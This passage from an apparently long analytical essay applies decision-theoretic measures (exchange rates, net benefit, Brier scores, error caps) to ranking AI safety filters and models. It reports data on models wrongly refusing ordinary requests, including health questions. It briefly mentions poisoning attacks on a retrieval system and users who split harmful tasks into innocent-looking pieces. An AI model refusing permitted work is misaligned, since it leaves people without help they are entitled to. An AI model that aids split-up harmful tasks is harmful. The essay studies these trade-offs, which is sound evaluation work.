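Gemini-2.5-Pro with limited thinking and Qwen-3-32B never rank first. The Gemini model is worse than GPT-4o on both measures. It also often failed to answer in the required format, and Simhi and colleagues warn that its results should be read with caution. Qwen-3-32B has slightly higher pragmatism than GPT-4o (97.43 against 97.33), but it ranks above GPT-4o only when w is below 0.004, and in that range Qwen-3-8B ranks above both.

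At very low and very high w, a default policy would beat every model. Always meeting the target (S of 0, U of 100) would win when w is below 0.06, and always giving it up (S of 100, U of 0) would win when w is above 3.68, or a λ of 365 at the 1% base rate. Qwen-3-8B and Claude Sonnet 4 lead the other models only in these ranges. Someone with such a high λ should probably not let any of these models make the decision.

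A change in π can reorder the models even when λ is fixed. With λ at 250 and π at 1%, w is 2.5 and GPT-5 with low reasoning leads. If π falls to 0.5%, w is 1.26 and Gemini-2.5-Pro leads. If π rises to 2%, w is 5.1 and the best policy is to always give up the target. π may change that much when a company moves an agent from one department to another.

### Rankings that hardly move

On other benchmarks, tests with different weights have barely changed the ranking. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) had seven AI models run a simulated online clothes shop for 30 to 45 days at a time. The score weights business results at 0.7, reliability (shipping orders on time and handling returns) at 0.2 and continuity (staying at work throughout) at 0.1. They recalculated it with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and again with business results alone. The top four models and the last one kept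 their places under all three weightings.

| Model | Business | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 |

The component scores show that the result is stronger than three trials suggest. Every model scored 1.000 for continuity, so only reliability and business results separate them. Each of the top four beats the next model on both, so no positive weights could reorder those four. Of the 21 pairs of models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol can change places, which happens when reliability has a little over half the weight of business results.

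The weights do affect another of the benchmark's findings, that human experts outscored every model. The experts averaged 0.708 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.700. But the experts did better only on reliability (0.944) and slightly worse on business results (0.599), so DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores higher overall if reliability has less than about a sixth of the weight of business results. The experts' lead also depends on counting some second attempts. If only the earliest completed attempts count, their average falls to 0.656.

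*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on answering financial questions with data tools. The overall score is the plain average of nine measures, which range from choosing the right tools to the quality of the final answer. Cao and colleagues tried dropping each measure in turn, giving equal weight to groups of measures, and replacing the average with the median. They compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau never fell below 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed order in any new ranking.

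These tests are fairly gentle, since dropping one measure out of nine changes the score only a little. The published figures allow a harsher test, which is to put much more weight on a single measure. The last-placed model, Qwen-3.5-9B, has a perfect score for step efficiency (completing tasks in few steps), mainly because it hardly uses the tools. It would rank first if only that measure counted. But step efficiency would need about 85% of the total weight before Qwen-3.5-9B overtook the leader, Claude-Opus-4.6, because the leader's advantage on the other eight measures is so large.

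### Why some rankings are stable

Two systems can change order only if each scores better on a different measure. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that change order at some weight is (1 − τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau between the rankings on the two measures. In StoreBench, 1 of the 21 pairs can change order, so τ is 0.90. In ManagerBench, 26 of the 28 pairs can, so τ is −0.86.

Business results and reliability go together because both depend on the ability to keep a shop running. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones also both depend on telling the two apart, but a more cautious model refuses more of both. Changing the exchange rate can therefore reorder models that differ mainly in caution, while the ranking of models that differ mainly in skill stays stable.

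Earlier results give a rough idea of how often safety rankings would change with the exchange rate. In OR-Bench, the two error rates had a rank correlation of −0.89. If error rates are normally distributed, about 85% of model pairs would change places at some exchange rate. The weaker correlation in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, −0.31, would mean about 60%. Many of these pairs would change places only at exchange rates that no operator would use, so the share that matters in practice is smaller.

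Researchers therefore can't defend their benchmark's weights by pointing to stable rankings on other benchmarks. Rankings that stay stable under different weights can also still shift when other parts of a benchmark change. When Raghuvanshi and colleagues extended the task from about a month to a year, and also changed the software through which the models worked, Muse Spark 1.2 rose from last place to fifth and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from fifth to last. When Cao and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the answers, two pairs changed places, one more than under any of their new weightings.

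### The cost of choosing the safest model

A ranking by harm alone treats the exchange rate w as infinite. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines the drawbacks of this using published results for 44 models from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests. The paper is mainly about routers, programs that send each request to one of several models. It argues that researchers often compare a router with whichever single model did best on the test data, even though nobody could have known beforehand which model that would be.

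On 393 harmful requests, the 44 models gave harmful answers 33.6% of the time on average. The safest model did so only 3.3% of the time, but it refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the group's median rate, which a comparison of harm rates alone would not show.

Whether the safest model's extra wrongful refusals are worth accepting depends on the median refusal rate as well as the ratio. Suppose the median model wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, so the safest one refuses 8.1%. Compared with a model that has the median refusal rate and the average harm rate, the safest model has 3.1 percentage points more wrongful refusals and 30.3 percentage points fewer misses. If 1% of requests are harmful, the break-even λ is about 10, and many operators would choose the safest model. With a median of 20%, the break-even λ would be about 41.

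The comparison with the next-safest models matters more. A rival with a harm rate of 4.3% and the same 5% refusal rate would be only one percentage point worse on misses. The break-even λ would then be about 307, and an operator with a λ of 100 should prefer the rival. Ranking by harm alone would put the safest model first in both cases.

It is also uncertain which model is safest. Two automated judges scored the same answers and ranked different models as safest, although their harm rankings were otherwise similar (Kendall's tau 0.859). Their over-refusal rankings differed much more (tau 0.498), with about a quarter of the pairs in opposite orders and only one model in both top fives. A crossing point calculated from one judge's scores could be far from one calculated from the other's.

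### A point, a curve or an average

An evaluator who knows where a system will be deployed can state one exchange rate λ and one base rate, then rank systems using those values. The result is easy to check and act on. But a benchmark usually serves many operators, and an operator whose rates differ learns little from that ranking.

A decision curve, or a table of ranges like the one for ManagerBench, lets each reader look up their own exchange rate and see how close it is to the nearest rate at which the ranking changes. People who run leaderboards usually want a single ranking, which a curve doesn't produce, but they can get one by averaging over the plausible rates.

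A familiar measure already does something like this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the request was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose an operator sets the cut-off at the threshold probability t, and charges 2(1 − t) for each miss and 2t for each false alarm. The two charges are in the ratio λ to 1, and they always add up to 2. The average loss per request is

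loss(t) = 2[(1 − t) × π × Miss + t × (1 − π) × FA].

Averaged over every t from 0 to 1, this loss equals the Brier score. A single harmful request with a score of s shows why. The filter misses it whenever t is above s, so its average loss is the integral of 2(1 − t) from s to 1, which is (1 − s)². That is the squared error. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use this result to argue that the Brier score is a measure of decisions as well as of forecasts. (They leave out the factor of 2, which makes no difference to a ranking.)

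Assel and two co-authors objected in 2017 that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds no clinician would consider. Half of the thresholds between 0 and 1 are above 50%, where a false positive counts for more than a missed disease. The reasonable range for a prostate biopsy, 5% to 20%, makes up only 15% of the full range. The problem is worse for dangerous requests. Thresholds for a λ above 99 make up 1% of the full range, so a filter's behaviour at those exchange rates hardly affects its Brier score.

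Log loss, another common measure, averages over the same thresholds but spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of λ, so rates from 10 to 100 count as much as rates from 100 to 1,000. This weighting suits a subject on which people disagree by factors of ten, but the logarithm has no limit in either direction, and one harmful request with a score of zero makes the loss infinite.

Flores and colleagues answer Assel's objection by averaging only over a chosen range of thresholds, from a to b. An evaluator raises every score below a to a, lowers every score above b to b, and calculates the Brier score. The evaluator then subtracts the Brier score of perfect predictions adjusted the same way, and divides by b − a. With a range of 1% to 10%, scores of 30% and 90% both become 10%. They should count the same, because any operator whose threshold is in that range would block both requests. A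 similar formula gives a bounded log loss.

Flores and colleagues tested the method on predictions of breast cancer, which help doctors decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%, which correspond to λ values from 59 down to 32. The team compared four models, one of which it had trained specifically for a 2% threshold.

| Measure (lower is better) | Model trained for a 2% threshold | The other three models |
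|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all thresholds | 0.0415 | 0.0263 |
| Log loss, all thresholds | 0.193 | 0.155 to 0.156 |
| Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000545 | 0.000662 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0123 | 0.0153 |

The specialised model ranks last over all thresholds but first over the range that doctors use. According to Flores and colleagues, it still ranks first if that range changes slightly, but it falls to last place as the range widens towards 0 and 1. Whoever chooses the range can therefore still determine which model ranks first, as with decision curves.

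Flores and colleagues, following earlier work by Hand, point out that AUROC is also an average over thresholds. For a calibrated model, the weight on each threshold depends on how often the model gives scores near it. AUROC therefore evaluates each model over its own mix of exchange rates, much as F1 does.

### What an average assumes

Decision curves and cost curves display the same information on different scales. A cost curve plots loss against the relative cost of the two errors. When the cut-off equals the threshold probability, its height is the loss in the formula above, and statisticians call it a Brier curve. As *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* shows, the two kinds of curve always agree about which model is best at a given threshold. In terms of this loss, the link between net benefit and weighted errors becomes

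net benefit = π − loss(t)/(2(1 − t)).

The divisor changes with t, so average net benefit can't be converted simply into average loss. If two models' curves cross, the two averages may rank the models differently. The paper concludes that neither measure can be added up across thresholds without further assumptions about costs.

For example, three businesses with λ values of 10, 100 and 1,000 want to jointly choose either the cautious or the permissive system. Each receives 10,000 requests, 1% of them harmful.

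- If they agree on how bad a harmful answer is, and differ over how much a refusal costs, they should measure everything in harmful answers prevented. That is the unit of net benefit. The average weight on a wrongful refusal is the average of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, which is equivalent to a λ of 27. The permissive system wins.
- If they agree on what a refusal costs, and differ over how bad the harm is, they should measure everything in wrongful refusals. The average λ is 370, and the cautious system wins.

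The two systems break even at an exchange rate of 33, so which one ranks higher depends on the unit, even though the systems and the three values of λ stay the same. Averaging over λ requires an explanation of why the values disagree, as well as their range.

Flores and colleagues prefer to average the Brier loss, for a reason that comes from medicine. A drug's side effects fall on sick patients as well as healthy ones, so patients who mind the side effects more also gain less from correct treatment. Net benefit ignores this by counting every true positive as 1. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes intervening harms both groups equally. That assumption fails for refusals, since few people would count the inconvenience to a poisoner who is turned away. Net benefit therefore seems the better unit for refusals, as long as the businesses agree on the harm.

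A benchmark could also survey operators and weight each exchange rate λ by the share who hold it, though it would still have to decide on the unit. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, train simple scoring rules to maximise a weighted sum of net benefit over chosen thresholds. They mention an earlier proposal by Talluri and Shete to use a weighted area under the net benefit curve to compare two models whose curves cross in the range of interest.

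Averaging over exchange rates is less useful when a system gives only yes-or-no decisions. Its two error rates are the same at every threshold, so the average equals its score at a single exchange rate within the range. For λ from 9 to 99, that rate is about 17 for the bounded Brier score and about 24 for the bounded log loss. An evaluator might as well state that rate directly. When a filter gives scores, the cut-off moves with the exchange rate, and the average measures how well the filter adapts. But the average also requires calibrated scores, which few filters provide.

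### When two systems are nearly tied

Crossing points are uncertain because the error rates are estimated from a limited number of test items. The last crossing, between GPT-5 with low reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4, has a 95% interval of roughly 2.8 to 5.2, given the size of ManagerBench's two sets of scenarios and assuming the errors in the two models' results are independent. At a base rate of 1%, this corresponds to a λ of about 280 to 520.

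Some of the ranges in the table may be sampling noise. Gemini-2.5-Pro leads GPT-4o by 1.4 points in the middle of its range, at a w of 1.18, with a standard error of about 2.5. The two GPT-5 settings differ by 1.3 points on harm avoidance and 2.6 on pragmatism, and each difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. Because the models answered the same scenarios, the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, but not by enough to settle these cases.

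Vickers and colleagues think that someone who has to choose between such a pair should take the option with the higher expected net benefit, however wide the confidence interval. A statistician might call the pair tied and refuse to rank it, but a hospital must either use a new test or not, and it can't suspend judgment as a scientist can. Keeping the old policy because the difference isn't statistically significant is also a choice, and it favours the old policy only because it came first. The uncertainty matters for a separate decision, whether to pay for more research before committing.

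An operator choosing between the GPT-5 settings should take the one that appears better, or the cheaper one if the price differs noticeably. At a w of 3, low reasoning leads by 1.2 points with a standard error of about 4.2. Shrinking the standard error to half that lead would take nearly 50 times as many scenarios, and if the true difference is about that small, a wrong choice would matter very little.

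A leaderboard can show two systems as tied, unlike an operator who has to choose one. Ranking them third and fourth when the test can't separate them implies that their order is known. The leaderboard could instead mark them as tied at that exchange rate and give the estimated difference with its interval, so that an operator who has to choose can still follow Vickers's rule.

The rule also requires fair estimates. A system that scores slightly higher on 100 prompts than its rival does on 10,000 is more likely to have been lucky, and the rival may be the better choice. The top scorer among many systems has usually been lucky as well. Bhatti and Vaddina measured this by choosing the safest of the 44 models on part of the data and testing it on the rest. When they divided the requests at random, the chosen model's harm rate on the rest was 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the safest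 model there.

When the second part contained different categories of harm, the gap was 11.3 points, because the chosen model gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the new requests, while in each new group at least one of the 44 models gave none. The gap was only 1.2 points when one of the two judges decided alone, and it was also much smaller on most of the other safety datasets tested. But an ordinary confidence interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were drawn. It doesn't account for kinds of harm that real users may ask for but the test never included, and for models with close ranks, this may be the larger source of uncertainty.

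## Unequal harms, partial answers and fixed limits

A single exchange rate weights all harmful answers equally and all wrongful refusals equally. Anthropic instructs Claude to consider how reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, how vulnerable those people are and whether they consented. An insulting joke and working instructions for a nerve agent differ on all of these, but a benchmark that labels prompts only as harmful or harmless counts them the same.

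### One severe harm among many minor ones

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. For 990 of these, the harm is minor, and the operator would accept 5 wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful answer. For the other 10, the harm is severe, and the operator would accept 5,000. The average λ over the 1,000 harmful requests is about 55. Two filters each block 2,000 harmless requests by mistake, but they miss different harmful requests.

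| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harms missed | 100 | 45 |
| Severe harms missed | 0 | 5 |
| Cost of misses at λ = 55 (in wrongful refusals) | 5,500 | 2,750 |
| Cost of misses at λ = 5 and λ = 5,000 | 500 | 25,225 |

Filter B misses half as many requests as Filter A, so it scores better at any single λ. With separate rates, however, Filter A scores better by the equivalent of almost 25,000 wrongful refusals.

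A single rate also puts the threshold in the wrong place. If p_c is the probability that a request leads to harm of category c, and λ_c is the rate for that category, refusing is right when

Σ λ_c p_c > 1 − Σ p_c.

The threshold is 1/6, or 17%, for a request that could lead only to minor harm, and 0.02% for one that could lead only to severe harm. An operator who used an exchange rate of 55 for every request would have a threshold of 1.8%. That operator would refuse a request with a 5% chance of minor harm and answer one with a 1% chance of severe harm, and both decisions would be wrong by the operator's own values.

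Weighting errors by severity sometimes changes the results very little. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gives errors on life-safety questions a weight of 3, errors on compliance questions 2 and other errors 1. Over 97 test runs, the weights changed the error rate by about 4%, though they could have changed it by up to about 17%. Errors were slightly more common on the life-safety questions, but in 87 of the 95 runs with full records the difference could have been due to chance.

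*HALF* (2025), a method for testing the fairness of language models, uses the same 3:2:1 weights for severe, moderate and mild areas of use. Weights this close together give a rare disaster little effect on the overall score. With a weight of 3 for severe harms and 1 for minor ones, Filter B would still beat Filter A, by 60 to 100. *HALF*'s more useful idea is that severity depends on the deployment, so a translation system moves into the severe class when a hospital uses it for consent forms. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) applies this idea to individual users, scoring how likely an answer is to harm a particular person separately from how bad the harm would be. For example, advice to take on a large debt is almost certain to hurt someone with no income.

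### What separate rates demand

Each category needs its own λ, base rate and miss rate, and the severe categories are the hardest to measure. In the example, severe requests are 1 in 10,000, so finding 100 of them in real traffic would mean reading about a million requests. Researchers usually write test prompts instead, but a small set gives a very rough estimate of the miss rate. If a test has 10 severe prompts, a single miss raises the measured rate by 10 points. At a λ of 5,000, that counts as much as a 5-point rise in the false-alarm rate.

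Weighting harms by severity also requires severity labels. For *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of prompts that combine text and images, GPT-4o scored each item from 0 (benign) to 10, with 7 and above for lethal or catastrophic harm. To save effort, it scored only some versions of each request, and disguised versions with the same intent were given the same score. About 31% of the items are severe, which helps in measuring errors on severe items but is far from the share in real traffic. The scores are also not exchange rates, since an average severity score counts a catastrophe rated 10 as only twice an injury rated 5.

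Even with the right λ for every category, the total can favor the worse option. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, give an example with two equal groups of patients. Both have a threshold of 6.25% (a λ of 15), and half of each group is ill. Treatment improves a sick patient's quality of life by 60 points in the first group and 45 in the second, and the harm to healthy patients is smaller in the second group by the same proportion. A prediction model finds 90% of the sick patients in the first group and 98% in the second. Its overall net benefit is 0.4693, against 0.4667 for treating everybody. But treating everybody gives slightly better total quality of life, because the model misses more sick patients in the group that treatment helps more. From their figures, treating everybody becomes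 the better option once a correct treatment is worth more than about 1.31 times as much in the first group as in the second, and here it is worth 1.33 times as much.

Requests can differ in the same way. Questions about overdoses and requests for rude jokes could both have a λ of 50, because with jokes the harm of answering and the loss from refusing are both small. An operator choosing one system for all requests therefore has to state how much is at stake in each category as well as the ratio. The ratio is enough if the operator sets a separate cut-off for each category, or if the same system is best in every category. Wang and colleagues treat disagreement between the groups as the warning sign.

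### Listing the effects of an answer

Another way to deal with unequal harms is to list what might follow from an answer and weight each item. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced such a system as *HarmAnalyst*, built with data on 17,000 prompts, and developed it further in *SafetyAnalyst* (2024). For each prompt, a language model names everyone an answer could affect, the actions that could harm or help them, and the effects of each action. It also labels each effect's likelihood, extent and timing. The harmfulness score is the sum, over all effects, of

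γ × W_action × W_likelihood × W_extent × W_immediacy.

Each W is a weight, and γ discounts effects that are beneficial or come later. Benefits count as negative, and the system classifies the prompt as unsafe if the total is above zero. An operator can read and change all 28 weights.

The system gave a question about how phishing scams work a total of −0.05, so it judged the question safe. The largest harm, to the people scammers target, added 0.21, and two kinds of financial loss added 0.07 each. The three largest benefits, such as better security training, subtracted 0.13 each. Li and colleagues suggest that a business could make the system refuse by giving financial loss more weight. Raising the two financial-loss items by a little over a third would be enough, but the 28 weights cover types of action, not types of loss, so the business would have to add a weight for financial loss.

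Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. In the fitted weights, a beneficial effect was 7.59% as important as a harmful one, so it takes about 13 benefits to offset one comparable harm. They take this as a sign that the people or models who labelled the prompts undervalued helpfulness.

The fitted weights would handle rare, severe harms badly. Effects with less than a 30% chance of happening get almost no weight, and an irreversible catastrophe counts no more than harm that people can undo with significant effort. An answer with a 1% chance of causing mass deaths would barely change the score. The cut-off at zero also implies an exchange rate. Because half of the 500 prompts were harmful, zero corresponds roughly to even odds on that set, or a λ of 1. Where 1% of requests are harmful, the same cut-off implies a λ of 99.

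SafetyAnalyst's average F1 on six benchmarks was 81.2, well above the best dedicated filter (71.7) and close to GPT-4 (81.6). The benefits contributed little to this. When Li and colleagues shuffled the benefit weights, F1 on one set of ordinary prompts fell from 90.9 to 89.9, but shuffling the harm weights lowered it to 78.6. Human annotators found only 54% of the listed harmful effects and 56% of the beneficial ones plausible. The number of harmful effects listed also matters, since the system generates roughly 210 for a typical harmful prompt and 90 for a harmless one. Li and colleagues warn that adding up harms and benefits will not be enough for safe decisions, partly because some values may have no common measure.

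### Between an answer and a refusal

A system can also help with part of a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. The model can answer directly, refuse and suggest alternatives, or give a "safe completion", which is general guidance without the details that would make it dangerous. An earlier model, o3, was trained only to comply or refuse. When asked for the electrical settings to ignite a firework compound from a distance, o3 gave them in full for one wording and refused outright for another. GPT-5 withheld the settings and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

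The training reward is a response's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. This also implies an exchange rate. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a probability p of being a severe violation, which scores zero for safety. Its expected reward is 1 − p. A safe alternative with helpfulness h has a reward of h, so it is better when p is above 1 − h. The implied λ is h/(1 − h), so it depends on how helpful the alternative is. It is 1 if the alternative is half as helpful as a full answer, 9 if it is 90% as helpful, and zero if it is a bare refusal with no helpfulness. Because the safety score can't go below zero, it reflects differences in severity only among milder violations, and a catastrophe scores the same as any other severe violation.

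Safe-completion training did better than refusal training in OpenAI's own tests. Human reviewers compared two models that differed only in this training. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. Failures were also milder, which the rate of unsafe responses alone would not show. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe response to a biology prompt, an automated grader rated the harm moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3.

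Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Health-ORSC-Bench*, measure partial answers in health. Following OR-Bench's method, they had the language model Kimi-K2 rewrite 2,306 harmful prompts as borderline ones, and kept the 31,920 that at least four of seven safety filters judged harmless. The hardest 1,000 are prompts that at least 10 of the 30 tested models refused. The table shows some of the models' refusal rates on these 1,000 prompts.

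| Model | All hard prompts | Biological and chemical harm | Medical misinformation | Mental abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 83.5 | 68.3 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1 | 83.5 | 41.7 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 20.7 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.4 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | 6.9 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The safe completion rate is the share of all responses that another model, Grok-4, judged to be safe and at least partly helpful. Qwen-Max and Meditron-7B both had low refusal rates, but Qwen-Max's safe completion rate was about 70% and Meditron-7B's was below 10%. GPT-5 had high rates of both refusal and safe completion, which is possible because Zhang and colleagues detected refusals by keywords. A reply that declines part of a request and helps with the rest can therefore count as both.

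Some of the prompts may not be harmless. Kimi-K2 was told to rewrite them without language that sets off moderation systems but to "retain the original prompt intention". Human annotators checked the categories of the original prompts but not the safety of the rewritten ones. One of the hard prompts asks how to alter the colours of skin images to support an "illusory" story about pigment cells, which reads like a request to fake medical evidence. Fifteen models refused it, perhaps rightly. Qwen-Max's near-zero refusal rate could therefore include some harmful compliance. Zhang and colleagues also say that safe completion includes a warning about risks, but they didn't instruct Grok-4 to check for one.

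Net benefit can accommodate a third action. Suppose a partial answer gives an innocent person a share v of the value of a full answer, and gives a malicious one a share u of the harmful help. Comparing the three actions in pairs, where p is the probability of harm, shows that

- a full answer is best when p/(1 − p) is below (1 − v)/[λ(1 − u)],
- a refusal is best when p/(1 − p) is above v/(λu),
- a partial answer is best in between.

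The middle range exists only if v is greater than u, meaning that the partial answer keeps a larger share of the value than of the harm. If λ is 99, v is 0.6 and u is 0.1, the system should answer fully when the probability of harm is below 0.45%, partially up to 5.7%, and not at all above that. If it could only answer fully or refuse, the threshold would be 1%.

To score a system, let R be the number of refusals and P the number of partial answers, with subscripts for harmful and innocent requests. Then

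net benefit = [R_harm + (1 − u)P_harm]/n − [R_inn + (1 − v)P_inn]/(λn).

The cautious system blocks 97 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones out of 10,000. If it gave partial answers instead of refusals, with the same v and u, its net benefit (times 10,000) would rise from −2 to about 48 at a λ of 10, but fall from 87 to 83 at a λ of 100. The two versions have the same net benefit at a λ of about 61.

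Researchers can estimate v from helpfulness ratings, but u is harder to estimate because it depends on what a malicious user still needs. u may also grow over a conversation, since, as Anthropic notes, people can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to water down an answer without saying so. A user who doesn't know that something is missing has no reason to look for it elsewhere, which reduces v.

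*ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. This reduces the loss from a wrongful refusal. If it halves that loss, λ doubles, so an operator with better refusals has reason to refuse more often.

### What a cap implies

Many teams avoid choosing λ by capping one error and minimising the other, as in the evaluation of Iris Content Guard with its 5% limit on false alarms. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes the standard form of this method, in which the capped error has higher priority. A cap on wrongful refusals therefore gives priority to avoiding them, which isn't always what a safety team intends.

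A cap on wrongful refusals also implies an exchange rate. Suppose an operator caps them at 2% of harmless requests, and at that limit its filter misses 20% of harmful ones. Raising the cap to 3% would cut misses to 15%. Out of 10,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, that would add 99 wrongful refusals and prevent 5 harmful answers. An operator who declines the change values avoiding a harmful answer at less than 99/5, or about 20 wrongful refusals. Now suppose lowering the cap to 1% would raise misses to 40%. That would avoid 99 wrongful refusals but allow 20 more harmful answers, so an operator who keeps the cap at 2% must also value avoiding a harmful answer at more than 99/20, or about 5 wrongful refusals. This puts λ, the number of wrongful refusals that equal one harmful answer, between about 5 and 20.

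When the steps between the filter's settings are small, the two limits meet, and the implied λ is the break-even rate between the settings just above and just below the cap. Minimising the weighted errors at this λ gives the same cut-off as the cap. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this link to solve problems with capped errors by finding suitable costs.

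As with balanced accuracy, the implied rate rises when harmful requests become rarer, even if the cap stays the same. It also changes whenever a new filter has a different trade-off at the cap.

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) edit a small part of a model so that it refuses a chosen category of request. They set the strength of the edit to refuse as many harmful prompts as possible while refusing fewer than 10% of harmless ones. For requests about crime, their version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 83.6% of harmful prompts and 2.6% of harmless ones, compared with 81.8% and 1.8% for a rival method, CAST, and 86.0% and 15.4% for another, WS-MLP2. If 1% of requests are harmful, their version is the best of the three for a λ between 44 and 528. Above that, WS-MLP2 is best, but a 10% cap rules it out at any λ.

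Kasliwal and colleagues relax the cap on wrongful refusals to 15% for health and legal questions, which they call gray areas. The higher cap makes sense as an allowance for harder cases, but it allows the highest rate of wrongful refusals in areas that include health, where leaving someone without advice can cause injury.

Caps can limit an error rate in a way that weights can't. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that weighting errors requires knowing their costs and doesn't guarantee that either error stays below a given level. Because a filter's true error may be higher than its error on the test data, methods for capped errors choose a stricter cut-off than the one that just meets the cap on that data. This keeps the true error within the cap with high probability. For example, an operator who wants 95% confidence that a filter misses no more than 1% of severe requests needs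 at least 299 severe examples, and with only 299 has to set the cut-off low enough to catch all of them. An operator could add such a guarantee to a net-benefit analysis, so it isn't a reason to leave λ unstated.

### Limits that admit no exchange

Some people would refuse certain requests no matter how many innocent users lose out. Anthropic has a short list of "hard constraints" that no instruction can change, such as never helping to create biological weapons, and leaves most other behaviour to judgment. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic argues that fixed rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

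One argument for fixed limits is that some harms are too large to trade. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to give real help toward weapons of mass death even when the person asking is probably a vaccine researcher. A very high λ would lead to the same refusal, though. An infinite λ would lower the threshold probability to zero, so Claude would have to refuse almost every biology question because almost any of them has some tiny chance of helping an attacker. A workable limit therefore has to be defined by the kind of content or level of risk it covers.

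*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes such a number explicit. Its proposed system withholds an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by more than a threshold α. If α is 0.69, an answer may at most double the odds. The rule ignores the answer's value, so the same limit applies to a cure for a disease and a piece of trivia. It also treats a rise from one in a million to three in a million as worse than a rise from 10% to 15%.

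A second argument appeals to rights. On this view, a person's claim not to be abused or killed doesn't weaken because a refusal would inconvenience many others, and it is wrong to add up small inconveniences until they outweigh a life. This argument is most convincing when writing the answer is itself wrong. Anthropic's example is sexual material involving children, which Claude must not write even for someone who says the material will be used to train a detection system. The argument is less convincing when the harm depends on what a stranger later chooses to do. Anthropic considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class that a burglar attends. A right never to be exposed to any risk would rule out that class and most chemistry lessons. Refusals can also affect rights, and Anthropic includes access to information and equal treatment among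 the values Claude must weigh.

The third argument is that nobody knows the probabilities. At a λ of 999,999 the threshold is one in a million, and no test can show whether a filter's estimate of one in a million is right. One reply is to use a range of probabilities instead of an exact one, though this still requires a value for λ. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) judges medical decisions by maximum regret, the most that a choice could lose compared with the best alternative. Suppose the probability of harm lies somewhere between one in a million and 1%. Refusing could lose at most about one wrongful refusal, and answering could lose up to 0.01λ − 0.99. Refusing therefore has the smaller maximum regret when λ is above about 199.

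Applying a fixed rule also involves uncertain judgments. Even if the rule is an absolute ban, a filter has to decide which requests the rule covers, and that filter has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5 included a safety margin for this reason.

A reasonable compromise is to set a fixed limit for the worst category and use net benefit for everything else. Suppose the operator of Filters A and B requires a filter to catch at least 95% of severe requests. Filter B misses half of them, so it is ruled out. The operator can then compare the remaining filters on minor harms at a λ of 5. A simple rule is easy to check, and a user can't argue a model out of it by claiming unusual benefits.

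The operator should still work out how many wrongful refusals the limit would cause. If raising the detection of severe requests from 95% to 99% increased false alarms from 0.5% to 3%, there would be 2,475 more wrongful refusals and 0.4 fewer answers to severe requests in every 100,000 requests. That is about 6,200 wrongful refusals for each severe request stopped, more than the 5,000 the operator was willing to accept. The operator should then either keep the limit at 95% or acknowledge that it accepts a higher rate.

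### Attackers who adapt

People who want to misuse an AI system respond to its policy, whereas a tumour looks the same whatever threshold a hospital sets for biopsies. The base rate and miss rate of misuse therefore both depend on the policy the operator chooses.

A permissive system may attract attackers. With 100 harmful requests among 10,000, the cautious and permissive systems break even at a λ of 33. Suppose attackers learn which system is permissive and send it 300 harmful requests, while the cautious one still receives 100. The permissive system then gives 90 harmful answers and the cautious one gives 3. The break-even λ falls to about 10, so the cautious system becomes the better choice for more operators.

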